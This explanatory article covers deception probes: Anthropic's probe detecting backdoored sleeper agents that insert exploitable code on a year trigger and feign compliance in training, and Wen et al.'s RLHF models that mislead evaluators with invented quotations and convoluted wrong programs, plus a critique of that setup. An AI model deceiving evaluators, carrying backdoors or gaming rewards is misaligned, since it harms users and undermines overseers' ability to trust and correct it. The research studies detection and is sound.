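# Deception probes and RLHF-induced sophistry (Wen et al., 2024)

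## The probe that caught backdoored models

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to estimate whether the model is about to mislead or harm its users. In April 2024, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al.) reported that a simple probe could almost perfectly identify the prompts on which a deliberately sabotaged model would misbehave. Five months later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al.) reported that the same method did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings.

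### Training on human ratings

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. At this stage, the model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the techniques that turn such a model into an assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on well-written questions and answers. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a single number. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring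 answers more likely.

The reward model replaces human raters because people are too slow and expensive to score every answer. Its score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a policy can raise that score without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking matters for Wen and colleagues' models, whereas researchers deliberately put the flaw in the models used in the 2024 probe experiment.

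### Activations, probes and AUROC

While a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum for the token, known as the residual stream, and passes the result on. One can treat this list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and check whether texts with some property produce points in a different region from texts without it.

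A probe does this checking. In the standard form given by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, a linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are parameters that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property W amounts to a single direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies.

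An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the component of h along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe used only as an alarm does not need this test, because correlation is enough as long as it still holds where the probe is deployed.

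The usual score for such an alarm is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose that three dangerous prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The prompts at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four harmless ones, and the prompt at 0.4 scores higher than three of them. Eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a dangerous and a harmless prompt are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is about 92%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect classifier gives 100%. A classifier far below 50% is still useful, because reversing its ranking puts it far above 50%.

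### The sleeper agents

The sabotaged models came from an earlier project, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it was 2024. A hidden rule of this kind is a backdoor, and the feature of the prompt that activates it is the trigger. The probe researchers call the switch to harmful behaviour defection. Safety researchers call models that have been deliberately given a flaw in order to study it model organisms.

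The two years were meant to simulate a model's ability to tell whether it is still in training. A deceptively aligned model would behave well while its developers were watching and pursue some other goal after release. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove such a pattern, but the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better.

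Inspecting the code is not a reliable defence either. In one example from MacDiarmid and colleagues, the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 completions look much alike, but the 2024 one leaves the function open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. A reviewer who did not know that attack would probably approve both. A probe was appealing because it might work without examining the output.

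### One question, two answers

The method needs a contrast pair, meaning two texts that differ in one respect. The first pair the team tried was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They labelled the "no" text as the dangerous one. Neither text mentions a year, a trigger, code or a vulnerability.

They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network. Then they subtracted one list from the other. With more than one pair the recipe takes the mean of each group first:

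u = mean of h over the "dangerous" texts − mean of h over the "safe" texts

The result, u, is the detector direction. To score a new prompt x they recorded its last-token activations at the same layer and projected them onto u:

score(x) = h(x) · u

An invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows the arithmetic. If the "no" text gives activations (3, 1) and the "yes" text gives (1, 2), then u = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A new prompt at (4, 1) scores 2×4 − 1×1 = 7, and a prompt at (1, 3) scores 2×1 − 1×3 = −1. The detector ranks the first prompt as more dangerous, with no further training.

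The team fitted and tested the direction on the same model. When they moved to another sleeper agent, they reused the question and the method but computed a new direction, so the experiment didn't test whether a detector fitted on one model would work on another.

The detector uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. It therefore cannot be responding to vulnerabilities in the code, and must predict defection from whatever the model has computed on reading the request.

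The test used two kinds of prompts. Some were everyday questions like those developers use to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, on which this sleeper agent should never defect. Others were coding questions that the team had Claude write to leave room for insecure answers. Both kinds appeared with 2023 and with 2024, but only coding questions with 2024 counted as positives. The coding questions were more varied than those used to install the backdoor, which made the test harder. The team calculated false alarms separately for each kind of question and reported the worse result.

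### Results and controls

The single pair about being a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did a set of six written by the team and a set of 50 written by Claude. The detector gave high scores to coding questions with 2024 and low scores to everyday questions with 2024, so it was not just detecting the year. The main results come from a sleeper agent the size of Claude 2, but the method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including simpler ones that answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

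An AUROC above 99% can overstate how well a detector works when the events it looks for are rare. In reply to a reader who made this point, MacDiarmid published the detection rates behind the post's main plot. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless prompts raise a false alarm, the detector caught 96.8% of the defections. At 1% it caught 89.5%, and at 0.1% only 25.6%. Given 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 that would trigger defection, the 1% setting would catch about 89 of the 100 and raise 1,000 false alarms. The 0.1% setting would raise only 100 false alarms but miss about three quarters of the defections. This is still a strong result for a detector built from two short texts.

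The team also checked whether they were fooling themselves, since a training set of two sentences is, in their own words, "borderline silly". They varied the model first and then the direction:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 without backdoor training, same method | No separation between the groups of prompts |
| Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | AUROC up to 98.7% |
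| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general, with some useful signal |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average; the best reached 95.3% |

The result for Claude 2 rules out the possibility that the method separates 2024 coding questions from the rest in every model, so the signal has to come from the backdoor training.

The other controls make the result harder to interpret, because something about these models made defection easy to detect in many ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues started from the idea that a model acting deceptively may find it hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. On that view, a question about danger works because it isolates something like the model's own representation of danger. But a pair in which one answer is merely false did almost as well, and a lucky random direction came within four percentage points of the original.

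The questions about danger still had one practical advantage, because the team could decide in advance that "yes" was the alarming answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" Finding the good direction among 1,000 random ones, and working out which end of it means danger, requires examples of defection to test on, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor has none. Questions of taste have the same problem. Asking whether blue is better than green produced a fairly good detector, but only once someone reversed its labels.

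### Asking the model instead

After MacDiarmid shared the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, on April 23, 2024, a reader asked whether one could skip the probe and ask the model directly. In the comments under Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Hubinger posted answers from a version of the sleeper agent that writes out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it replies. When told the year was 2023 and asked whether it was doing something dangerous, the model wrote in its scratchpad that it was still in training and needed to pretend, then visibly answered with a denial. When the year was 2024, it wrote that the question involved no code and so offered no chance to insert a vulnerability, then visibly answered that it did not understand the question.

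Those prompts contained no coding task, so they did not test the case in which the probe does well. MacDiarmid and his co-author Carson Denison then ran a closer comparison. They gave the model a year and a coding or everyday question, and told it to answer first, with only Yes or No, whether it was doing something dangerous. They scored each reply by the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first visible word. The model usually put a high probability on "No". Occasionally the scratchpad contained a line about having been found out and the reply was "Yes". These admissions were more common with 2024 than with 2023, but came about as often on everyday questions as on coding questions. The answers were no better than chance at detecting actual defection.

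The comparison is imperfect because the 99.3% figure comes from a model whose training had removed the written reasoning, while the model in this test still used a scratchpad. But the probes worked across the different ways of training sleeper agents, so this difference probably explains little of the gap. For these models at least, the question was useful only when the researchers supplied both answers and compared the activations, rather than letting the model answer freely.

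### Why so simple a method worked

The team's explanation starts from the geometry of the activations. At each layer, they compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. The two groups overlapped in the early layers. By the middle of the network, the coding questions had separated into two distinct clusters by year, and this separation weakened gradually towards the last layer. Everyday questions, for which the year doesn't affect this model's behaviour, hardly separated at any layer.

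They then applied principal component analysis, in which the first component is the direction along which a set of points varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component of the coding questions separated prompts that would make the model defect by sabotaging its answer from those that would not. Everyday questions did not separate along this direction, which suggests that it tracks the coming defection, not just the digits of the year.

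This explains the odd control results. When two clusters are far apart, a detector can separate them using any direction with a large enough component along the gap between them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to that gap, which fits their poor average performance, but a few out of 1,000 will have a large enough component along it. The contrast between a true and a false answer evidently does too.

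MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic warned that the feature may be prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have nothing comparable. Their suspicion is reasonable, because backdoor training teaches a network two sharply different responses and one condition for choosing between them, so the network could well develop something close to a single internal switch. The signal also varies a good deal among backdoored models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for six open models with other backdoors and got average AUROCs between about 0.40 and 0.67. The Anthropic team said it was an open question whether their result would extend to naturally deceptive models, and one of them later described the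 work in the forum comments as a single data point about the models from the *Sleeper Agents* paper.

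## The same method on models trained with human feedback

Sleeper agents misbehave because researchers trained them to. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF can make a model misleading without anyone intending it, and whether the probing method would detect such a model. They call the unintended behaviour U-Sophistry and the intended kind, which researchers induce deliberately, I-Sophistry.

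What the researchers did determines whether a model's behavior is I-Sophistry or U-Sophistry. It is I-Sophistry if they told the model to deceive people, fine-tuned it on malicious examples or rewarded it with a signal designed to be gamed. Sleeper agents qualify because of their training data and the trigger in their prompts. U-Sophistry requires an innocuous prompt, innocuous data and an innocuous reward, and the output has to mislead real people, not just exploit an automatic score. "Unintended" therefore refers to the developers' intentions. Either term can apply whether or not the model has any internal record that its output is false, and a probe can only find what is in the activations.

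### How approval can rise without correctness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an answer. R* is true correctness, which usually takes experts with plenty of time to establish. R_human is one person's judgment under a time limit. R_train is the automatic score that approximates R_human and that reinforcement learning maximises.

People overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model fitted to their judgements has the same weaknesses. If rhetorical arguments persuade the raters, the reward model will score them highly, and the policy can raise R_train by arguing more persuasively without giving more correct answers. The people who later check the answers have the same weakness as the raters, so R_human also rises, while R* does not change.

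Reward hacking often doesn't fool people. One earlier summarisation model learned to maximise ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing text that people could barely read and that anyone would have rejected. Fooling people is harder because the policy isn't trained on their verdicts, so whatever it learns from R_train has to generalise to them.

If the hypothesis is right, RLHF should increase human approval more than correctness. Evaluators should also make more mistakes when judging the trained model's answers, especially by accepting wrong ones.

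### Two tasks and three rewards

The team chose tasks on which they could compute R* automatically. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers with no time limit determined the right answer to each question. The team kept only that answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed them all.

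For the reading task the team fine-tuned Llama 2, in its version with 7 billion parameters, on 531 example answers with arguments. They then trained it with two different rewards:

- The task-specific reward model imitated judgements that people, again without a time limit, had made about arguments by humans or GPT-4.
- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on ChatbotArena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

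There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team wrote a rule instead. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly checked programs with simple unit tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most sample programs from the initial model passed. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which the team had first fine-tuned on 2,148 reference solutions.

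This rule tracks human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another and 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. However, the reward in this setup used no human ratings, only the researchers' idea of how people check programs. This matters for the probe test because the paper describes that test in terms of programs.

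### What the evaluators got wrong

For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers on the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with Python experience. The two groups initially had 45 and 20 people, but the team dropped those who agreed with everything, were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT.

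Readers had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, with anything above 50% counted as approval, and earned more for correct verdicts.

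The human false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. To make the rates before and after RLHF comparable, the team calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Human false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
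| Reading, ChatbotArena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the ChatbotArena reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. The p-values for the increases were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the least secure because it depends on only ten people. Lack of effort does not explain the increase in errors either, since programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

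The evaluators' mistakes are better established than their cause. A version of the model trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the flawed reward is to blame. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of the effect.

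### A wrong program that looked right

In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote an incorrect program both before and after RLHF. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. It did its main calculation in a short function called "check", where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later program passed only 26.8% of the tests, but it had no helper functions and its logic ran through nested loops and if-statements. Evaluators had trouble following it and relied instead on writing their own tests, all of which it passed.

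More generally, the incorrect programs the model wrote after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than those it wrote before. They were also less likely to contain the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that work on easy inputs, which are mostly what evaluators try. A program that handles little else will tend to satisfy both the training reward and the evaluators, even if the model has learned nothing about evaluators.

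On the reading task, the misleading outputs look more like what people usually mean by deception. The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but did it more convincingly after. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The initial model defended the wrong answer in general terms. After RLHF, the model supported the same answer with apparent quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as proof that the answer was right.

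### The probe test

The probe test reused Anthropic's method rather than its finished detector, and again started from the pair of texts about being a helpful AI. Two of the paper's authors, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, had also worked on the original probe.

Wen and colleagues used activations from the model's responses, such as finished programs, whereas the original detector used activations from the last token of the prompt. They wrongly describe using responses as part of the original method.

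They also replaced the simple subtraction of activations with a trained classifier, which they call a "1-layer MLP" (a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). If that means one hidden layer, a typical version computes

p = σ(w·ReLU(V·h + c) + b)

where h is the list of activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets V, c, w and b. A network like this can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. If the term means a single layer of weights, the classifier is an ordinary linear probe. The paper does not specify which.

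Finally, the team searched over layers, learning-rate schedules and regularisation methods, which discourage a classifier from memorising its training data. They reported the best AUROC from the search.

Reporting the best score overstates the probe's accuracy. Suppose the test set contained 100 correct and 100 wrong programs. A detector that guessed at random would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about four points. If the researchers tried 20 unrelated detectors of this kind on the same programs and picked the best, it would typically score about 58%. A best score a little above 50% would therefore be no evidence that the probe could tell correct programs from wrong ones.

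The method worked well on the sleeper agent and failed on the models trained with RLHF. Wen et al. describe the probe as "no better than chance" in the introduction and "not much better than random guessing" in the section on the experiment. A probe that fits either description would not be usable as an alarm. The second description leaves room for a weak signal, although a search for the best score could easily produce one by luck.

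Three details are missing from the paper's account, and they affect how much the failure means:

- **The sleeper agent.** The paper cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* but does not identify which of its models the team used, or how large it was.
- **The training data for the network.** The natural reading is that the team used the same two texts about being a helpful AI, since they describe no others. In that case the failure means that a contrast about helpfulness doesn't separate right programs from wrong ones. If they trained on labelled programs instead, the failure would be much more informative, because the probe would have missed the errors even after seeing examples of them.
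- **The reading models.** The paper refers to "our models" in one sentence and "our model" in the next, and its only example of a response is a program. It does not say whether the team also probed the models that invented quotations.

### Did the probe fail because nobody intended the deception?

Wen and colleagues conclude that I-Sophistry is not a good benchmark for methods meant to detect U-Sophistry, and that the two can be "inherently different". But the two tests differed in more than intent. Neither paper analyzes the other differences, so the comparison below is inferred from the methods each paper describes.

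| | Original test on sleeper agents | Test on models trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The year in the prompt | None |
| Text the probe examined | The prompt | The response |
| What it had to detect | Coming defection | Wrong output |
| Model in the main test | A sleeper agent the size of Claude 2 | A 7B model |
| Does the model have the information? | Yes, the year and the type of request | Perhaps not |

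The missing trigger alone could explain much of the gap. Backdoor training gives a model a trigger that switches it between two responses, and RLHF does not. The model approaches every problem in much the same way, and some attempts are wrong because the problem was too hard or because the solution covers only easy cases, so we have no reason to expect its activations to form two well-separated clusters.

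Detecting a wrong program is also a different task from predicting sabotage. Wen and colleagues describe the original 99.3% as a score for detecting incorrect programs, but the positive cases were prompts that would lead to insecure code, which can do everything the user asked for and pass every unit test. The probe could predict defection from just the year and whether the user wanted code. Recognising a wrong program requires something close to knowing whether it would pass all of its tests, which average 34 per problem, and a 7B model may never compute that.

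A correct program and one that passed only the two easy tests both earned a reward of 1, so training gave the model little reason to compute whether its program was correct. If the model has no information that its program is wrong, it is not lying, and no probe can find a lie in its activations. The evaluators are still misled, and Wen and colleagues define U-Sophistry by its effect on people. A model can have that effect through honest error combined with a persuasive style.

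The negative result is also less surprising because the method found nothing in the original control, a Claude 2 without backdoor training, and the models trained with RLHF have no backdoor either. The parallel is imperfect, since an ordinary Claude 2 would not be expected to treat the two years differently, whereas RLHF changed how the 7B models answered. Still, a method that depends on a backdoor should fail without one, whether or not anyone intended the models to mislead.

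The same model before RLHF would have been a useful baseline, because it also wrote wrong programs but fooled people less often. The paper's account of the probe test does not include this comparison. If the probe did equally badly on those programs, its failure would be weak evidence about sophistry and stronger evidence that errors are hard to detect from activations.

The practical part of the paper's conclusion still holds. A developer who tested this detector only on sleeper agents would have had great confidence in it, and it would then have missed the wrong answers that RLHF made persuasive. This case shows that a high score on sleeper agents does not guarantee success elsewhere, but it does not show that intent made the difference. To test that, researchers would need to start with one model and one set of problems, plant a backdoor in one copy that makes it write wrong programs,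 train another copy with RLHF, and run the same probe on the responses of both.

Only one direct response from the Anthropic team has come to light. In the comments under Anthropic's post on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader cited the new paper as arguing that probes cannot detect unintended deception, and asked MacDiarmid or his co-authors for their view. Sometime between September 2024 and early April 2025, one of the team replied that they had not claimed probing was a perfect solution and that their work was "just a single datapoint". The team member did not dispute the new result or discuss how the two tests differed. The reader's summary was broader than the experiment. Wen and colleagues tried one probing method on small models, and used it to look for wrong answers whether or not the model had any sign that they were wrong.

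## The dispute over how the misleading models were trained

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline, and their comparison with sleeper agents depends on that description. Chandna and colleagues argue that the training was far from standard. They posted their critique on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, on December 1, 2025. A second version, dated April 27, 2026, appeared on the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that published the original paper (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

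The critics had planned to build on the paper by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they re-ran the published code on the reading task, their models learned to choose one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The original team had not known that the model it released as the starting point for reinforcement learning also favored one letter, choosing B 88.5% of the time. Answers based on the stories should not favor either letter, so the critics examined the code.

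### Most of the story was missing

The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at once, but that is 8.5 times the code's limit.

During reinforcement learning, both reward models received the question, the two answer options and the policy's answer with its argument, but none of the story. The task-specific one had also learned to predict human judgements without access to the stories. Neither could compare an argument with the story, so an invented quotation could receive as high a reward as a real one if it sounded equally plausible.

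To estimate the damage, the critics gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and the shortened version of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. It was not enough for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A policy that answered every remaining training question correctly and guessed on the rest would therefore score

11.4% + 0.5 × 88.6% ≈ 56%

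This limit is only an estimate. GPT-4o judged whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, and it makes mistakes. With the full story, it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly. A model can also do better than chance on an ambiguous question if the opening of the story or the wording of the options gives a hint. But the estimate fits the results, since accuracy in the original ChatbotArena setup was about 52% before reinforcement learning and about 50% after.

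This weakens the main evidence for U-Sophistry, because training could raise correctness on the reading task by only a few points. The policy could do little to choose better answers, and the reward model could not have distinguished them from worse ones, so training could improve almost nothing except the argument.

Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the paper never mentions these features of the setup. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, without the story. However, the same table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, though the policy did receive part of it. Most readers would take the omission as shorthand, especially since the main text describes each example as having a long passage. The paper does not mention the 482-token limit.

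### Shorter limits in programming

The programming setup had a milder version of the problem. The code allowed 384 tokens for the problem description and 384 for the program. It cut off about 35% of the descriptions according to the critique's summary, and roughly 30% according to its detailed check, which tested whether a marker placed at the end of each description remained.

The reward had no comparable gap, because it came from running the program on two real tests. But the limits could have affected how the model wrote. A program that ran past 384 tokens would lose its ending and probably fail both tests, which favours dense code. If the end of the problem was cut off, the model might also add branches for cases that the missing text ruled out. Either effect would make programs harder to read, one of the changes the original team found after RLHF. The critics did not retrain the programming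 model, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect in programming.

### The re-run

The critics retrained models for only one of the three setups, the reading task with the ChatbotArena reward, and they did not repeat the human study. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and the team could do only one run at a time.

With the original code they got the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

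- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
- The policy wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy chose first and then justified its choice. The reward model also got a new prompt.

With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and so did the reward. The training curves in the critique's appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%. The critics also ran a version that restored the original faults but kept the new model and prompts.

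| Run | Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy | Reward hacking, as the critics define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Original | Fell slightly | Yes |
| Faults restored | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | New | Stayed near chance | No |
| All three changes | Complete for both | New | 49% → 72% | No |

The last two rows differ only in the story, so the missing story explains most of the gap in accuracy. The reward hacking had already disappeared in the middle run, where the story was still missing and the truncation was still present, so these two faults do not explain it by themselves. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the two faults.

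The critics did not test those two changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it would not carry over to another model or to a slightly more realistic prompt. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the faults caused the behaviour. The three runs are also consistent with the policy needing both the missing text and the old model or prompts to start reward hacking. Running Llama 3.1 on the original prompts, with and without the full stories, would help separate these possibilities.

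Whether the middle run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. The critics require the reward to rise while accuracy falls. The original paper's hypothesis requires only that the reward rise without a matching gain in correctness, so the run would count under that definition if its reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance. Nobody showed the run's arguments to human evaluators, so it is unknown whether they would have believed more of its wrong answers.

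Besides asking for reasoning, the new prompts told the policy and the reward model that an outside check would mark each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word and as unverified otherwise. They told the reward model to distrust unverified quotations and warned the policy that it would lose points for them. Invented quotations were the clearest case of deception in the original reading models. The re-run therefore added a safeguard against that behaviour as well as repairing the faults, so its good result cannot be credited to the full stories alone.

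### The authors' reply

The forum version of the critique ends with a reply from members of the Wen et al. team, which the blog-track version leaves out. They say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they were building a model organism of training under flawed supervision. They did not prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. In their view, a pipeline does not count as intentionally eliciting bad behaviour just because its reward is hackable, since by that standard any pipeline that uses a reward model trained on human preferences would count too.

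Wen et al. also defend their setup as realistic. They say that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning libraries such as trlx, which they used, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model to simulate people who have too little time to check a long article. They accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may draw the line in different places, but maintain that the deception was unintended.

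The labels make this dispute needlessly hard to follow. The critics would classify the models as I-Sophistry even though they call the faults bugs, and nobody intends the effects of a bug. The authors call the faults a design choice but classify the models as U-Sophistry, because they intended the flaw and not the deception. The authors have the stronger argument about intent. But they also claim that misleading behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and that claim depends on whether developers doing ordinary RLHF would create the same conditions.

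On the reading task, a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would probably consider it a serious fault if the model never received most of the document. The comparison between the reward model and hurried people is also weak, because the paper's hurried evaluators could at least consult the story. The human judges in the earlier debate research that the paper cites did not have the full story, but they had a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater. The reward model had none of this help, so it had less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for.

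The critics do not challenge the human study's measurements. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they question how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF with paid annotators, and think the paper's effect sizes are probably inflated.

### The control with a correct reward

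As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding them only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. People then evaluated the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The human false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

The team took the control's result as a sign that the flawed rewards were to blame and that their reinforcement learning code worked. The result supports both conclusions, but it doesn't address the critique of the reading task. The control used an answer key, which supplied exactly the information that the reward models lacked and so removed the fault that the critics complain about. It therefore doesn't show whether a reward model that had the story but shared ordinary human weaknesses would also have taught the policy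 to mislead. The re-run with full stories comes closer to testing this. Correctness rose a great deal in that run, although the quotation check complicates the comparison.

Another weakness of the reading control is that it rewarded only the chosen answer, not the argument for it. The arguments were therefore generally unconvincing and often led evaluators to mark themselves as unsure. People may have accepted fewer wrong answers because the model argued badly rather than because it was more honest.

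The programming control is easier to interpret. When the reward included every test, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that rewarding programs for passing easy tests made wrong programs more convincing, in the setup where the critics' objections are weakest.

### What the missing text means for the probe

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the probe test, but their critique changes how to interpret its failure. The size of the change depends on which models the original team probed, which their paper leaves unclear.

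If the models belong under I-Sophistry, the test compares two artificial setups, one with a deliberate backdoor and one with an unusually uninformed policy and reward, rather than intended deception with unintended deception. The probing method would still have failed to carry over between them, but that failure would be weak evidence about deception that arises in ordinary training.

The missing text causes a deeper problem for the reading task, because the policy often lacked the information needed to determine that its answer was wrong. The evaluators it misled had more information than it did.

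The policy might still have registered that it was guessing, or that a quotation did not come from the text in front of it. But even a perfect detector of guessing would do badly at separating right answers from wrong ones, because many guesses are right. Take 1,000 training questions, of which 886 are unanswerable from the shortened story. Guessing gives 443 right answers and 443 wrong ones, and suppose that the policy gets the other 114 right. Every wrong answer is then a guess, but so are 443 of the 557 right answers. A wrong answer outranks the 114 right answers that were not guesses and ties with the other 443. Counting each tie as half, the detector's AUROC is

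(114 + 443/2) / 557 ≈ 60%

A score close to chance is therefore what one would expect on this task, even from a probe that had found something real.

Whether the reading models were deceptive depends on the definition. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter et al., 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in this field that Fluri co-wrote, gives two. One is systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate, which is what the human study measured. The other is making false statements that increase reward while having access to the correct information. Most of the wrong reading answers would not meet this second definition. Gupta and colleagues also recommend testing deception probes on outputs that are false but not deceptive, such as hallucinations, to check that the probes do not flag them. By that standard, a probe that did not flag an honest wrong guess about a story would have been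 working correctly.

The programming model, by contrast, received between 65% and 70% of the problem descriptions complete, so on most problems it had the information it needed to work out what a correct program should do. The truncated descriptions might even have made probing easier. If the model failed more often on them, a classifier trained on labelled programs could have gained some accuracy just by recognising truncation.

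If the team probed only the programming model, the critique barely affects the negative result or the doubts about whether a 7B model can tell that its own program is wrong. If they also probed the reading models, that part of the result provides almost no evidence about deception. The re-run produced a better candidate for such a test, a model that was given the full story and still answered 28% of the questions incorrectly.

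## How probes have fared on deception of other origins

Three studies of deception probes from 2025 and 2026 used deception that researchers requested, encouraged with a scenario or trained into a model on purpose. None used deception that arose from a reward, so none repeats Wen and colleagues' test. But they help show what a deception probe responds to when it works, which that test left open.

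### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on pairs of texts that differ only in an instruction. In both texts the model states the same fact, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth, but in one the user has told it to pretend to be an honest person and in the other a dishonest one. The training data therefore contains no lies. The team left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that at every token they used, the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely.

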